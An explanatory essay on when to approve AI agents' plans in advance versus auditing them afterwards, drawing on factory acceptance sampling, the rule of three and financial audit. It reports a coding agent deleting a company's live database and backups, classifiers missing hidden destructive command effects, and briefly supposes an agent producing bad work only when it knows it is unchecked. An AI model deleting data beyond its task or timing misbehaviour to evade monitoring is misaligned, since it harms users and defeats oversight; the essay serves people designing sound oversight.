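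The comparison is also with approval as people actually practise it, and a programmer who reads every command carefully may do much better than the average tester. Anthropic reported that the March version missed 17% of 52 real cases, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly have been between about 9% and 30%. It conceded at the time that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone that careful. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

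### Commands that do more than they appear to

Some dangerous commands look harmless to anyone who only reads them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two that Claude Code's auto mode allowed. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular program. The program deployed it but also replaced a source file with a comment. In the other, a command for updating a database also deleted three of its tables. The user had requested both commands, and neither the user nor auto mode's classifier could see the extra effect in the command's text.

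*Shall We Approve?* proposes running the command first in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system where it can do no damage, and giving the approver a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough reason to block the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part the user needed. With the report, the median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

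A rehearsal like this lets the approver judge a plan's consequences as well as its description, which is one of the advantages of an audit. It works well for files and databases, which software can copy. An email to a customer is harder to rehearse, because the sandbox can show what the agent would send but not how the customer will react.

### How many actions are irreversible

In its February study of agents, Anthropic had Claude judge a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. This suggests that a company requiring approval only for irreversible actions might need to check fewer than one in 100 beforehand and could leave the rest for later.

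But a task can involve many actions. If each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. In reality, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so many coding tasks will have none and other tasks will have several. A company therefore needs to count the irreversible actions in its own work before deciding how many approvers to employ.

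The 0.8% figure has other limits. It covers a single provider, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. Claude judged each call without seeing the whole session, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several steps. Anthropic also couldn't separate real actions from tests. The study counts actions regardless of how much damage they do, so an email about a late order and the deletion of a company's only database would each count once.

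### A deleted database

In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single instruction to the company's cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and the backups stored with it, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

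The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent had used an access token the company had created for managing web domains. He hadn't known the token could also delete stored data. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation, and the newest backup he could recover himself was three months old.

At first Railway seemed unable to help. A few days later it restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and these had survived. The outage could not be undone, so a large share of the harm, but not all of it, was recoverable.

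Crane found the problem within minutes, so a faster audit would hardly have helped. A copy that the agent couldn't reach saved the data. An approver might have stopped the instruction, but only if she had known that a token for web domains could delete a database. Claude Code's default rules now require the classifier to block the deletion of stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, although this depends on the classifier recognising that a command would delete such data.

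Railway has since extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours to the part of its system that the agent used. Deletions there can now be reversed for two days, so an audit is useful if it happens within that time. Suppose an agent deletes an old, rarely opened archive, and an auditor reviews all deletions once a week. Only deletions from the last two days are still recoverable, or about 29% if they are spread evenly over the week. An auditor who checks every day can recover them all.

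### Correcting a run as it happens or afterwards

An audit may also find the mistake that made a task fail. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested AI models on the same failures with and without the whole record, to see whether having it makes the mistake easier to find. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, with customers, orders, refunds, stock and company documents. In one type of task, the agent must work out what a customer is owed for late deliveries. It has to find the current policy among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds and avoid confusing the customer with someone of the same name.

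A program checks the final state of the shop exactly, down to the cent. Canale and Soulis collected 62 runs, averaging 66 steps, in which small AI models failed consistently. They kept a failure only if the agent rarely recovered when restarted, because success after a correction is weak evidence of the correction's quality if the agent often succeeds on a second try anyway.

In the after-the-fact test, a model that knows the run failed reads the whole record and chooses one step and one replacement action. The researchers restore the shop to its state just before that step, carry out the replacement and let the original agent continue. They do this five times. They also do five placebo runs, in which they repeat the agent's original action at that step instead. The score is the difference between the two success rates, in percentage points.

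One 44-step run shows why the placebo is necessary. The agent had issued the refunds, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models tested replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once under the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the refund issued just before the email. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes out of five if that refund was left alone, so the correction scored −60 points.

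In the live test, a supervising model sees the run up to each irreversible action, which here means a refund, a cancellation, an email, a change to the stock records or the declaration that the task is complete. It can let the action go ahead or replace it, but it can intervene only once in a run. It doesn't know whether the run will fail, and the researchers mixed in 25 successful runs to measure false alarms. Four models took both tests on the 62 failures:

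| Model | Improvement after the fact (points) | Improvement live (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, is statistically significant. The model intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only three of the 25 successful ones, so it could recognise a run in trouble, but it had difficulty choosing when to intervene and how to correct the agent. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, it made the agent look something up, such as a policy or an order, instead of correcting the pending action. It also tended to intervene early. The agent then had to make the important decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

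The test after the fact is easier than a real audit because the model starts with a run already identified as a failure, while an auditor usually has to find the failure first. The researchers can also return the shop to any earlier moment, which isn't possible in a real shop once an email has been sent. Even so, the best of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, improved the success rate by only 51.3 points, and there were five failures that no model could repair.

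The advantage of having GPT-6.1 Sol diagnose failures afterwards also disappears if auditors check only a small sample. If it diagnosed 5% of failures, the average improvement across all failures would be 2.3 points, compared with 30.6 from supervising every run. To match supervision, audits would have to cover about 68% of failures with GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, even if the organisation could undo everything. These comparisons leave out what an organisation learns from a diagnosis.

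Live supervision takes more work because the model must decide at each irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol produced about two and a half times as much text per run when supervising as when diagnosing a failure afterwards. The results come from one simulated workplace, and one small model accounted for 41 of the 62 failures. With so few runs, a real difference for the other three models could easily have gone unnoticed.

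### The price of an automatic audit

Automatic audits can be so cheap that sampling saves little money. Cong, He and colleagues (2026) report in *LatentRiskBench* that their AI auditor costs $0.0028 per action, with a median delay of 0.43 seconds. If the kettle shop's agent produces 1,000 plans a week with 20 actions each, auditing all 20,000 actions would cost $56, compared with $15,000 for human review and delay in the earlier example.

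An auditor needs to see what led up to an action as well as the action itself. Cong and colleagues wrote 100 cases in which the final step looks routine but breaks a company rule because of an earlier event. For example, an agent might send a promotional email to an outside marketing platform after including internal pricing information in the draft. A checker given only the final action caught 9% of the violations, while one that also reconstructed the earlier events caught 96%. A person asked to approve a single command, with little idea of what led up to it, may miss violations for much the same reason.

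The researchers designed these cases to be invisible in the final action, so the size of the gap partly reflects how they built the test. They also tried the auditor on records from a real company's marketing agent, but only after the agent had acted. Their figures suggest how such a check might perform, but they don't come from a test in which the auditor could block a working agent.

In that company's records, the auditor wrongly flagged 2.5% of the acceptable actions. If the kettle shop used it to check all 20,000 of its weekly actions before they ran, and nearly all of them were good, it would wrongly stop about 500 a week. At five minutes each, staff would need 42 hours to clear them, twice the time they have for checking. Cong and colleagues suggest checking actions with outside effects before they run, and auditing lower-risk internal ones later or by sample. If 0.8% of the shop's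 actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, and the shop checked only those in advance, it would check 160 actions a week and wrongly stop about four.

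## Factory inspection: what a sample can show

Anyone who checks only some of an AI system's plans has to judge the rest from the sample. Factory inspectors face the same problem, and engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, worked out much of the mathematics in the 1920s.

### Accepting a lot from a sample

Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, ask how much inspection a factory needs. Inspectors received parts in *lots*, batches made under much the same conditions. Checking every part often cost more than it was worth, and it was pointless if the test destroyed the part. They propose *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector draws a random sample of *n* items from the lot and counts the defective ones. She accepts the lot if she finds no more than a set number, *c*, and otherwise inspects all the remaining items.

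By chance, a sample can contain a larger or smaller share of defective items than the lot it came from. Dodge and Romig call the chance that a lot just bad enough to reject will pass the *consumer's risk*, and the chance that a lot of normal quality will fail the *producer's risk*. An *operating characteristic curve* plots the chance of accepting a lot against the share of its items that are defective, so it shows both risks.

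Take a plan with a sample of 50 that allows one defect. If each item has a probability *p* of being defective, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^50, and the chance of finding exactly one is 50p(1 − p)^49. The lot passes in either case, so:

Chance of acceptance = (1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49

With 1% defects, the two terms are 60.5% and 30.6%, and the lot passes about 91% of the time. With 5% defects, they are 7.7% and 20.2%, and it passes about 28% of the time.

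| Share of items defective | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 3% | 56% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 3% |

This sample works well for distinguishing a lot with 1% defects from one with 10%, but a lot with three times the intended defect rate still passes more than half the time. At defect rates well below 1%, nearly every lot passes, so the result gives almost no evidence of whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

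A sampling plan that allows no defects in the sample may protect the buyer no better than one that allows some, even though it looks stricter. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) compares plans for lots of 1,000 items. Under every plan compared, a lot with 3% defects has a 10% chance of passing. Normal production has 0.45% defects.

| Sample size | Defects allowed | Chance that a normal lot fails | Average number inspected per lot |
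|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

The plan with the smallest sample needs the most work, because more than a quarter of normal lots fail and then need a full inspection. An organisation that investigates a whole week of an agent's work after one error in a small sample can likewise expect to investigate many normal weeks in full.

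### The current standard

The American military developed its own sampling schemes during the Second World War, when it couldn't inspect every munition, according to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*. The international standard ISO 2859-1 descends from them. Its current edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, came out in January 2026 and replaced the 1999 edition.

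Under the standard, a buyer and a producer agree on an *acceptance quality limit*, the highest average defect rate they will tolerate, then look up a sampling plan in its tables. In the American version, a limit of 1% and lots of 151 to 280 items give the plan above, which samples 50 items and allows one defect.

The standard also adjusts the amount of inspection according to recent results. If quality gets worse, the inspector moves to a tightened plan, which here increases the sample to 80 items and still allows only one defect. A lot with 5% defects then passes about 9% of the time instead of 28%, but a lot with 1% defects passes only 81% of the time. If quality stays good, the inspector can take smaller samples, and the 2026 edition adds a procedure for skipping some randomly chosen lots. ISO intends the refusal of lots to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer. An AI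 agent may not respond to either kind of pressure, but the team that maintains it will notice if it has to pay for the extra checks.

### Approval by sample

Inspectors usually sample a batch before the factory releases it, so acceptance sampling is a form of advance approval, although people often associate sampling with later audits. The kettle shop could do the same by holding each day's 200 refunds, checking 50 and releasing all 200 if no more than one of them is wrong. Staff would do three quarters less checking, but all 200 customers would still have to wait.

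The probabilities are the same if the shop pays the refunds first and draws the sample later. ISO lists maintenance records and administrative procedures among the things its plans can cover. But a failed sample stops the lot only if it is drawn before release. Afterwards, staff can only look for the other mistakes and undo what they can. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes how office staff who find too many wrong records from a period can check every record from that period and redo the bad ones.

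Fully inspecting every failed lot limits the average number of errors left over, even if the work gets much worse. In one of the chapter's examples, inspectors take 50 items from lots of 2,000, allow two defects, and fully inspect any lot that fails. Whatever the incoming defect rate, the average rate after inspection never exceeds about 2.7%, and it is highest when between 4% and 5% of incoming items are defective. If 15% are defective, nearly every lot fails and is fully inspected, so only about 0.2% of items are still defective afterwards. But the guarantee depends on finding and correcting every defect in a failed lot, which the shop might manage with double refunds but can't with emails.

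Dodge and Romig also advise against mixing batches that are likely to differ in quality. If 900 routine refunds and 100 disputed ones go into a single lot, a random sample of 50 will include only about five disputed refunds, and an auditor could easily miss a high error rate among them. Each lot of AI plans should therefore come from one version of the agent doing one kind of task.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

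The statistician W. Edwards Deming showed that sampling is sometimes the wrong choice. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule he gives in his book *Out of the Crisis*.

Suppose inspecting an item costs *k₁*, a defect that gets through costs *k₂*, and a share *p* of items are defective. If the factory inspects a share *s* of the items, the average cost per item is:

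Cost = s·k₁ + (1 − s)·p·k₂ = p·k₂ + s(k₁ − p·k₂)

The choice of *s* affects only the last term. If *p* is greater than *k₁/k₂*, the bracket is negative, every inspection saves money, and the factory should inspect everything. If *p* is less than *k₁/k₂*, every inspection loses money, and the factory should inspect nothing. For the same reason, auditing 5% of plans was never the cheapest policy in the earlier cost calculation.

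In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair once it was inside a set. Testing was therefore worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, yet the company tested all 60 circuits in each television, wasting nearly $18 per set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even error rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so the store was right to check every transaction.

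The rule assumes that a test of the finished product will reveal every defect that gets through, which is how the television maker knows its repair bill. A company that never hears about some of its errors, such as double refunds, will underestimate the cost of its errors and inspect too little.

Using a sample to predict later output also requires a stable defect rate. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, says a manufacturer can't rationally predict tomorrow's output unless the process is in *statistical control*, meaning that its variation is purely random. He adds that this is not a natural state for a manufacturing process, and that people achieve it by finding and removing unusual causes of variation one at a time. An AI agent's error rate may be no steadier, since it can change with a new model, a new refund policy or an unusual week of complaints.

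### Why factories still sample

Dodge and Romig thought a factory with steady quality could often do without inspection. They wanted sampling because people and machines fail "spasmodically", and quality can then drop gradually or all at once. Even when Deming's rule calls for no inspection, SPC for Excel advises checking enough items to know that the supplier's process is still stable.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 plans a day, checking one costs $5, and a bad plan that gets through costs $500. Checking every plan saves money only if more than 1% are bad. If 0.1% are bad, the company should check none of them. Then an update raises the rate to 5%. Bad plans now cost $25,000 a day, while checking everything would cost $5,000, so the company loses an extra $20,000 each day until someone notices.

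Auditing 20 random plans a day costs $100. After the update, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one bad plan on the first day and an 87% chance within two days. Before the update, it includes one on only about one day in 50. If such an episode happens once a year and the audits reveal it two days sooner, a year of audits saves $40,000 and costs $36,500. The company can also use the sample to estimate the error rate, which it needs for Deming's rule.

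Deming was unenthusiastic about acceptance sampling, which he said "does not build quality that is not already there". In his experience, most defects came from the system people worked in, such as poor design or bad materials, which only management could change. Correcting refunds one by one likewise doesn't prevent further errors by an agent that can't see the telephone records.

### Switching between full inspection and sampling

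Harold Dodge published a method in 1943 for products that come off a line one at a time. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the method, known as continuous sampling plan 1 or CSP-1, and its many variants. The inspector chooses a run length, *i*, and a sampling fraction, *f*, and then follows these steps:

1. Inspect every item until *i* in a row are good.
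2. Then inspect only a fraction *f* of the items, chosen without bias.
3. As soon as one of the inspected items is defective, go back to step 1.

With a constant defect rate *p*, the long-run share of items inspected is f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i). The table shows this share for a run of i = 100 and a fraction of f = 10%, assuming inspectors catch every defect in the items they inspect and replace each defective item with a good one.

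| Items defective before inspection | Share inspected | Items defective after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

An organisation could use the same steps to decide when to relax approval of an AI agent's plans. Staff would approve every plan until 100 in a row were good, then audit one in ten, and return to full approval if they found a bad one. The common advice to relax approval as an agent proves reliable often lacks such a rule for restoring it. But if the error rate jumps to 5% while staff are auditing one plan in ten, an average of 200 plans will run before they find a bad one, and about nine other bad plans will go unnoticed.

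CSP-1 still limits bad items if the error rate isn't constant, but the limit is also weaker, as Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*. Hryniewicz illustrates the worst case with an "evil demon" who always knows which stage the inspection has reached. The demon makes 100 good items to end the full inspection, then only bad ones. On average, nine get through before the inspector picks the tenth and the cycle begins again. Nine bad items therefore get through in every 110, or 8.2%, compared with a maximum of about 1.1% for a constant error rate. Hryniewicz notes that critics find the demon unrealistic for a factory. It is more realistic for an AI agent that can tell whether someone is checking its plans.

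Staffing is also difficult, because a single defect sends inspectors from checking 10% of items back to checking all of them, and they may suddenly have ten times as much work. In a variant called CSP-2, they return to full inspection only if they find a second defect within a set number of items after the first. CSP-3 adds a check of the next four items after the first defect, in case something has suddenly gone wrong. Other variants lower the sampling fraction in stages as results stay good.

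### The rule of three

These methods deal with errors common enough to appear in a sample. When errors are rare, an auditor will usually find none, and the organisation has to decide how much a clean sample should reassure it.

If a share *p* of plans are bad, the chance that *n* random audits all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

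n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If *n* audits find no errors, the error rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean audits and 0.3% after 1,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can't rule out a death rate of 2%.

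To show that fewer than one plan in 100,000 is catastrophic, an organisation would need to audit about 300,000 plans and find no catastrophic ones. At the 50 audits a week from the earlier example, that would take 115 years. If the auditors found one catastrophic plan, they would need about 474,000 audits in total to support the same claim. The result would also apply only to the agent they had audited, so they would have to start again with a new model.

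Even then, the organisation would not have shown enough, because a rate of one in 100,000 gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over 100,000 plans. For that chance to be below 1%, the rate would have to be below about one in ten million, and showing that would take 30 million clean audits.

An organisation would usually notice a catastrophe, such as a deleted database, even without audits, so it could skip them and count the plans that run without causing one. But if the true rate were one in 100,000, it could expect three catastrophes in the 300,000 plans it needed to run. Reviewing those plans before they ran would provide the same evidence, and careful reviewers could stop the catastrophic ones.

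The rule gives an upper limit, which is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later decisions out of caution can backfire. For instance, a company that used 0.3% as the chance of a $1 million loss after 1,000 clean audits would put the expected loss at $3,000 per plan and might pay for approval of every plan. The paper says it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using all the available information. For an AI agent, that includes its permissions. If the agent has no means of deleting the database, the company can rule out that action without 300,000 audits.

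Dodge and Romig did not intend sampling to protect against the worst defects. They wrote in their 1941 paper that characteristics vital to how a product works may be unsuitable for sampling if the factory can inspect every item. A handbook from Western Electric, the Bell System's manufacturing company, gives a defect that could injure someone as an example of when to check every unit. Inspectors can also give some items a greater chance of selection, as financial auditors do with larger payments and nuclear inspectors do when they look for deliberate removal of material. This helps only if they know where the danger is likely to be.

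### Auditors who miss errors

All these calculations assume that an inspection "never overlooks a defect", as Dodge and Romig say of their theory. If auditors catch only half of the bad plans they examine, a lot with 5% bad plans looks to them like one with 2.5%, and its chance of passing the 50-item sampling plan rises from 28% to 64%.

If auditors catch a fraction *e* of catastrophic plans, the rule of three becomes 3/(n·e). At a catch rate of 80%, they need 375,000 clean audits to show that fewer than one plan in 100,000 is catastrophic. At 13.6%, the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, they would need about 2.2 million. An organisation also has to know its auditors' catch rate. It can measure this by planting bad plans among the real ones, as Anthropic did, but only for the kinds of error people have thought of.

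AI auditors remove much of the cost of auditing. But at the 2.5% false-alarm rate reported in *LatentRiskBench*, 300,000 good single-action plans would produce about 7,500 false alarms, which people would have to review and dismiss before they could call the sample clean. If the auditor can't recognise a particular kind of catastrophic plan, no number of clean audits can establish an upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

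## Financial audit: checks before payment, samples and continuous monitoring

Governments also have to decide whether to check spending before or after the money goes out. The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the world body for national audit offices, compared the two approaches in *The Lima Declaration* (1977).

### Pre-audit and post-audit of public money

The declaration calls a check before the fact *pre-audit* and a check after it *post-audit*. A national audit office that carries out pre-audit can prevent damage, but it takes on "an excessive amount of work" and blurs legal responsibility. Post-audit makes clear who is accountable. It can also lead to compensation for the damage and help prevent the breach from recurring.

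The earlier cost calculation leaves out responsibility. Suppose an official orders 500 chairs at twice the going price and the audit office approves the payment. If someone later questions the price, the official can point to the approval, and the audit office has a reason not to look closely at a decision it approved. If the audit office reviews the purchase only after payment, the official made the decision alone. Similarly, if a member of staff approves every batch of the kettle shop's refunds, the team that maintains the AI agent may feel less responsible for its mistakes.

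INTOSAI calls effective pre-audit indispensable for managing public money, but allows other bodies to do it and leaves each country to decide whether its national audit office should. Post-audit is an indispensable task of every national audit office, whether or not it also does pre-audit. A company could divide the work the same way, with the team that runs an AI agent approving its plans and independent auditors examining them later.

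The declaration is a statement of principle by auditors and contains no data on how well either check works. It states that an audit can rarely cover everything, so auditors will usually need samples, which should follow a set model and be large enough to support a judgement. It also calls for a particularly exhaustive audit of public contracts and public works because they cost so much.

### Monetary unit sampling

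If auditors choose invoices at random, a $50 invoice is as likely to be in the sample as a $500,000 one. *Monetary unit sampling* selects individual dollars instead. The auditor examines the whole invoice containing each selected dollar, so an invoice's chance of selection rises with its amount.

Suppose a company's ledger lists $10 million of payments, and the auditor can tolerate a total error of up to $300,000. For 95% confidence, when she expects to find no errors, she uses a factor of 3:

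Sample size = $10,000,000 × 3 / $300,000 = 100

Sampling interval = $10,000,000 / 100 = $100,000

The auditor picks a random starting point within the first $100,000 of the ledger, then selects every 100,000th dollar after that. She is certain to examine any invoice for more than $100,000, because it must contain at least one selected dollar.

| Recorded amount | Chance of examination |
|---|---|
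| $100 | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 1% |
| $25,000 | 25% |
| $100,000 or more | 100% |

The factor of 3 comes from the rule of three, applied to dollars instead of plans. If fake invoices make up $300,000 of the ledger, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the 100 selected dollars will be from a fake invoice.

Suppose the ledger contains 10,000 invoices, one of which is a fake for $150,000. A simple random sample of 100 invoices has a 1% chance of including it, while the monetary unit sample always will. A fraudster who knows this might split the fake into 15 invoices for $10,000 each. If these are scattered through the ledger, the monetary unit sample still has about a 79% chance of including at least one. A rule that requires approval for payments above $50,000 would miss all 15.

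An auditor who expects some errors needs a larger sample. In HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial*, an auditor uses audit software to check an account of about $46.4 million. She can tolerate errors of 3% and expects 1%, and the software calculates that she needs to contact 219 customers. The factor of 3, which assumes no errors, would give a sample of only 100.

A sample sized on the assumption that it will contain no errors may not support the auditor's intended conclusion if it contains one. Suppose one of the 100 selected invoices is recorded at $5,000 but should have been $4,000, an error of 20% of the recorded amount. With no errors, the upper limit on the total error would have been $300,000. For the first error, a standard method adds 1.75 × 20% × $100,000, the amount each sampled invoice represents, which raises the limit to $335,000. The auditor can no longer say with 95%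 confidence that the total error is within $300,000, so she has to examine more invoices or ask the company to correct its accounts.

Ordinary statistical estimates are unreliable in financial audits because the samples often contain few errors or none. The US National Academies point out that if every sampled item is correct, the estimated standard deviation of the total error is zero. Taken at face value, this would mean the auditor was certain that the ledger contained no errors.

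Even a successful audit of this kind only sets a probable upper limit on the total error. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* gives an example in which there is a 95% probability that the error in an account is no more than $28,702.70. The auditor can tolerate an error of up to $29,000, so she accepts the account as fairly stated, although it could still contain a fraud of $20,000.

The method also depends on the recorded amounts. An invoice entered as $100 that should have been $10,000 has only a 0.1% chance of selection, and an invoice that nobody entered has no chance. If the kettle shop's auditor samples from the list of refunds, she won't find customers who were owed a refund and didn't get one, because they aren't on the list. To find them, she has to sample from the list of late orders.

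An organisation could use the same method for an AI agent's plans by replacing the recorded amount with the most harm each plan could do. Suppose 1,000 plans could together do up to $500,000 of harm, and the auditors have time to examine 50. The sampling interval is $500,000 / 50 = $10,000, so they will examine every plan that could do at least $10,000 of harm, while a plan that could do $100 of harm has a 1% chance of being examined. The method depends on someone estimating the maximum harm correctly. The founder of PocketOS, for example, would have put a very low figure on the instruction that deleted his database.

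### Letting procurement officers buy without prior approval

Checks before payment can raise the cost of what an organisation buys. *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tested this in an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. The 600 procurement officers in the experiment worked in 26 districts and bought routine supplies, such as paper and printer toner, for public offices. The Accountant General's office had to approve the paperwork before a supplier could be paid.

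The researchers randomly assigned officers to four groups. The first group received more autonomy. These officers had a cash balance they could spend without prior approval, and the accounting office could demand only the documents on a fixed list. The second group could earn bonuses for getting good value. The third received both the autonomy and the chance to earn bonuses, and the fourth continued as before. The researchers recorded each item's features as well as its price, so they could tell whether an officer had paid less for the same product or bought a cheaper one.

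Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. The bonuses had little effect on average.

The result depended heavily on the approver. Autonomy lowered prices most for officers whose accounting office left many approvals until the end of the financial year. Where the office didn't cause delays, autonomy did much less, but the bonuses worked. This makes sense if suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money. An officer who can't control the wait also has less to gain from searching for a better price. Autonomy led officers to spend more time on procurement, but the extra time lowered prices only where approvers had been causing delays.

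The finding is therefore evidence against slow approval, but doesn't show that approval is harmful in general. It also relies on comparing prices, which would reveal an inflated invoice but not an order for toner that the office never needed. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the study, suggests that governments combine greater autonomy with rigorous post-audit of purchases. That seems sensible, but the experiment tested autonomy and bonuses, not different levels of post-audit.

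The size of the effect suggests that the earlier calculation may have favoured approval too much by putting the cost of delay at $10 per plan. If delay adds 9% to the price of a $1,000 order, it costs $90. With a 5% audit and nothing recoverable, the break-even harm then rises from $1,844 to $11,844, nearly 12 times the value of the order. Few mistakes in a $1,000 order could do that much harm. The 9% comes from one province and from a partial relaxation of approval, so it won't apply exactly to other organisations. But a company can estimate its own cost of delay by measuring how long its approvals take and asking suppliers what they would charge for prompt payment.

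### Continuous auditing at AT&T

Bell Laboratories, where Dodge and Romig developed their sampling methods for telephone parts, later looked for a way to audit AT&T's computer systems every day, an approach known as *continuous auditing*. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, first published in 1991) describes the Continuous Process Auditing System, which Bell Laboratories built for AT&T's internal auditors.

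*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes auditing software that worked from the daily reports a company's systems already produced for managers. A copy of each report went to a separate workstation, where the software extracted figures such as the number of bills due, the number held back because of errors, and the total amount billed. It compared these figures with each other and with what the auditors expected, and raised an alarm if they didn't fit.

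Vasarhelyi illustrates the checks with a fictitious system for billing long-distance calls. Records of calls arrive on magnetic tape, and 2.3 tapes make one dataset on average. A dataset contains about 130,000 calls at an average of $0.71, and 47% of customers get a 25% discount. Each tape should therefore lead to about $35,400 of billing:

(130,000 / 2.3) × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400

If 100 tapes arrive and the company bills only $2 million instead of about $3.5 million, something has gone wrong between the tape rack and the printer. The auditor can check the figures at each stage to find out where.

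Checks on totals like these catch large faults, such as a lost batch of bills, but often miss small ones. In the example, the number of tapes per dataset might normally vary between 1.8 and 2.8, about 22% either side of the midpoint, so a 5% loss at that stage would look like ordinary variation. Similarly, a kettle shop that checked only its daily refund total would miss three double payments.

AT&T's system was still an ex post audit, because it worked from reports of what had already happened. Vasarhelyi contrasts this with real-time monitoring, which can interrupt or alter a process while it runs. The AT&T system's advantage was that it detected problems sooner, because software ran tests every day that auditors would normally do once a year. Auditors investigated only when the software found an exception.

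Experience with the system suggested four levels of alarm. The lowest concerned faults in the auditing system itself. The second went to the managers who ran the operation, the third called in the auditors, and the highest warned top management of a serious crisis.

Setting all this up probably cost more than a traditional audit. The knowledge needed to write the rules was scattered among manuals, system charts, managers and auditors, and Vasarhelyi admits that there was "very little validation of the rules". He also warns that when a company automates a clerk's work, it loses the supervisor who used to check the clerk, and with her the "sniff test", the ability to notice something odd that nobody had thought to write a rule about. A company can lose the same kind of check when an AI agent takes over refunds from a person whose colleagues would have seen what she was doing.

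### The cost of alarms

More than 30 years later, few organisations use continuous auditing, largely because of the number of alarms it produces, according to Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025) in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*. When auditors can't investigate every alarm, some organisations go back to sampling or switch the system off.

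*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2006) reports on a pilot at the engineering company Siemens, where preventing "alarm floods" was a critical task. The solution was to rank the alarms and send each one to the person whose job it concerned. ISACA's *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management* still lists alarm fatigue as a barrier to adopting continuous monitoring. Auditors who get too many alarms have much the same problem as programmers who get too many permission prompts.

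As with automatic checks on AI agents, most alarms are false when errors are rare. If a company makes a million payments a year and 1,000 are wrong, a rule that catches 90% of the wrong ones and flags only 2% of the correct ones will raise 20,880 alarms. Investigating them at 15 minutes each takes 5,220 hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than two and a half people.

Tightening the rule is a clumsy way to reduce the number of alarms. A company that gets too many alarms from flagging payments above $50,000 can raise the limit to $75,000, but it may have to run the system again to find out how many remain. Svanberg and colleagues propose using a machine-learning model trained on past errors to estimate the probability that each record is wrong. Auditors then investigate only the records whose probability is above a threshold, which they can adjust to suit the time they have.

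Deming's all-or-none rule, applied to one record at a time, gives the best threshold. If investigating an alarm costs $20 and correcting a real error saves $400, investigating is worthwhile when the probability of an error is above 5%. Svanberg and colleagues say that companies often don't know these amounts precisely, so auditors may have to choose a threshold by the amount of work it creates.

The researchers developed their method with the agency that manages pensions for Swedish government employees. Employers sometimes fail to report that a person has left a job, and the mistake can stay in the register for years. The researchers had records for 131,039 people, with more than 130 possible indicators for each. In 6,538 cases, about 5%, someone had corrected the date a job ended, and the researchers used those cases to train the model.

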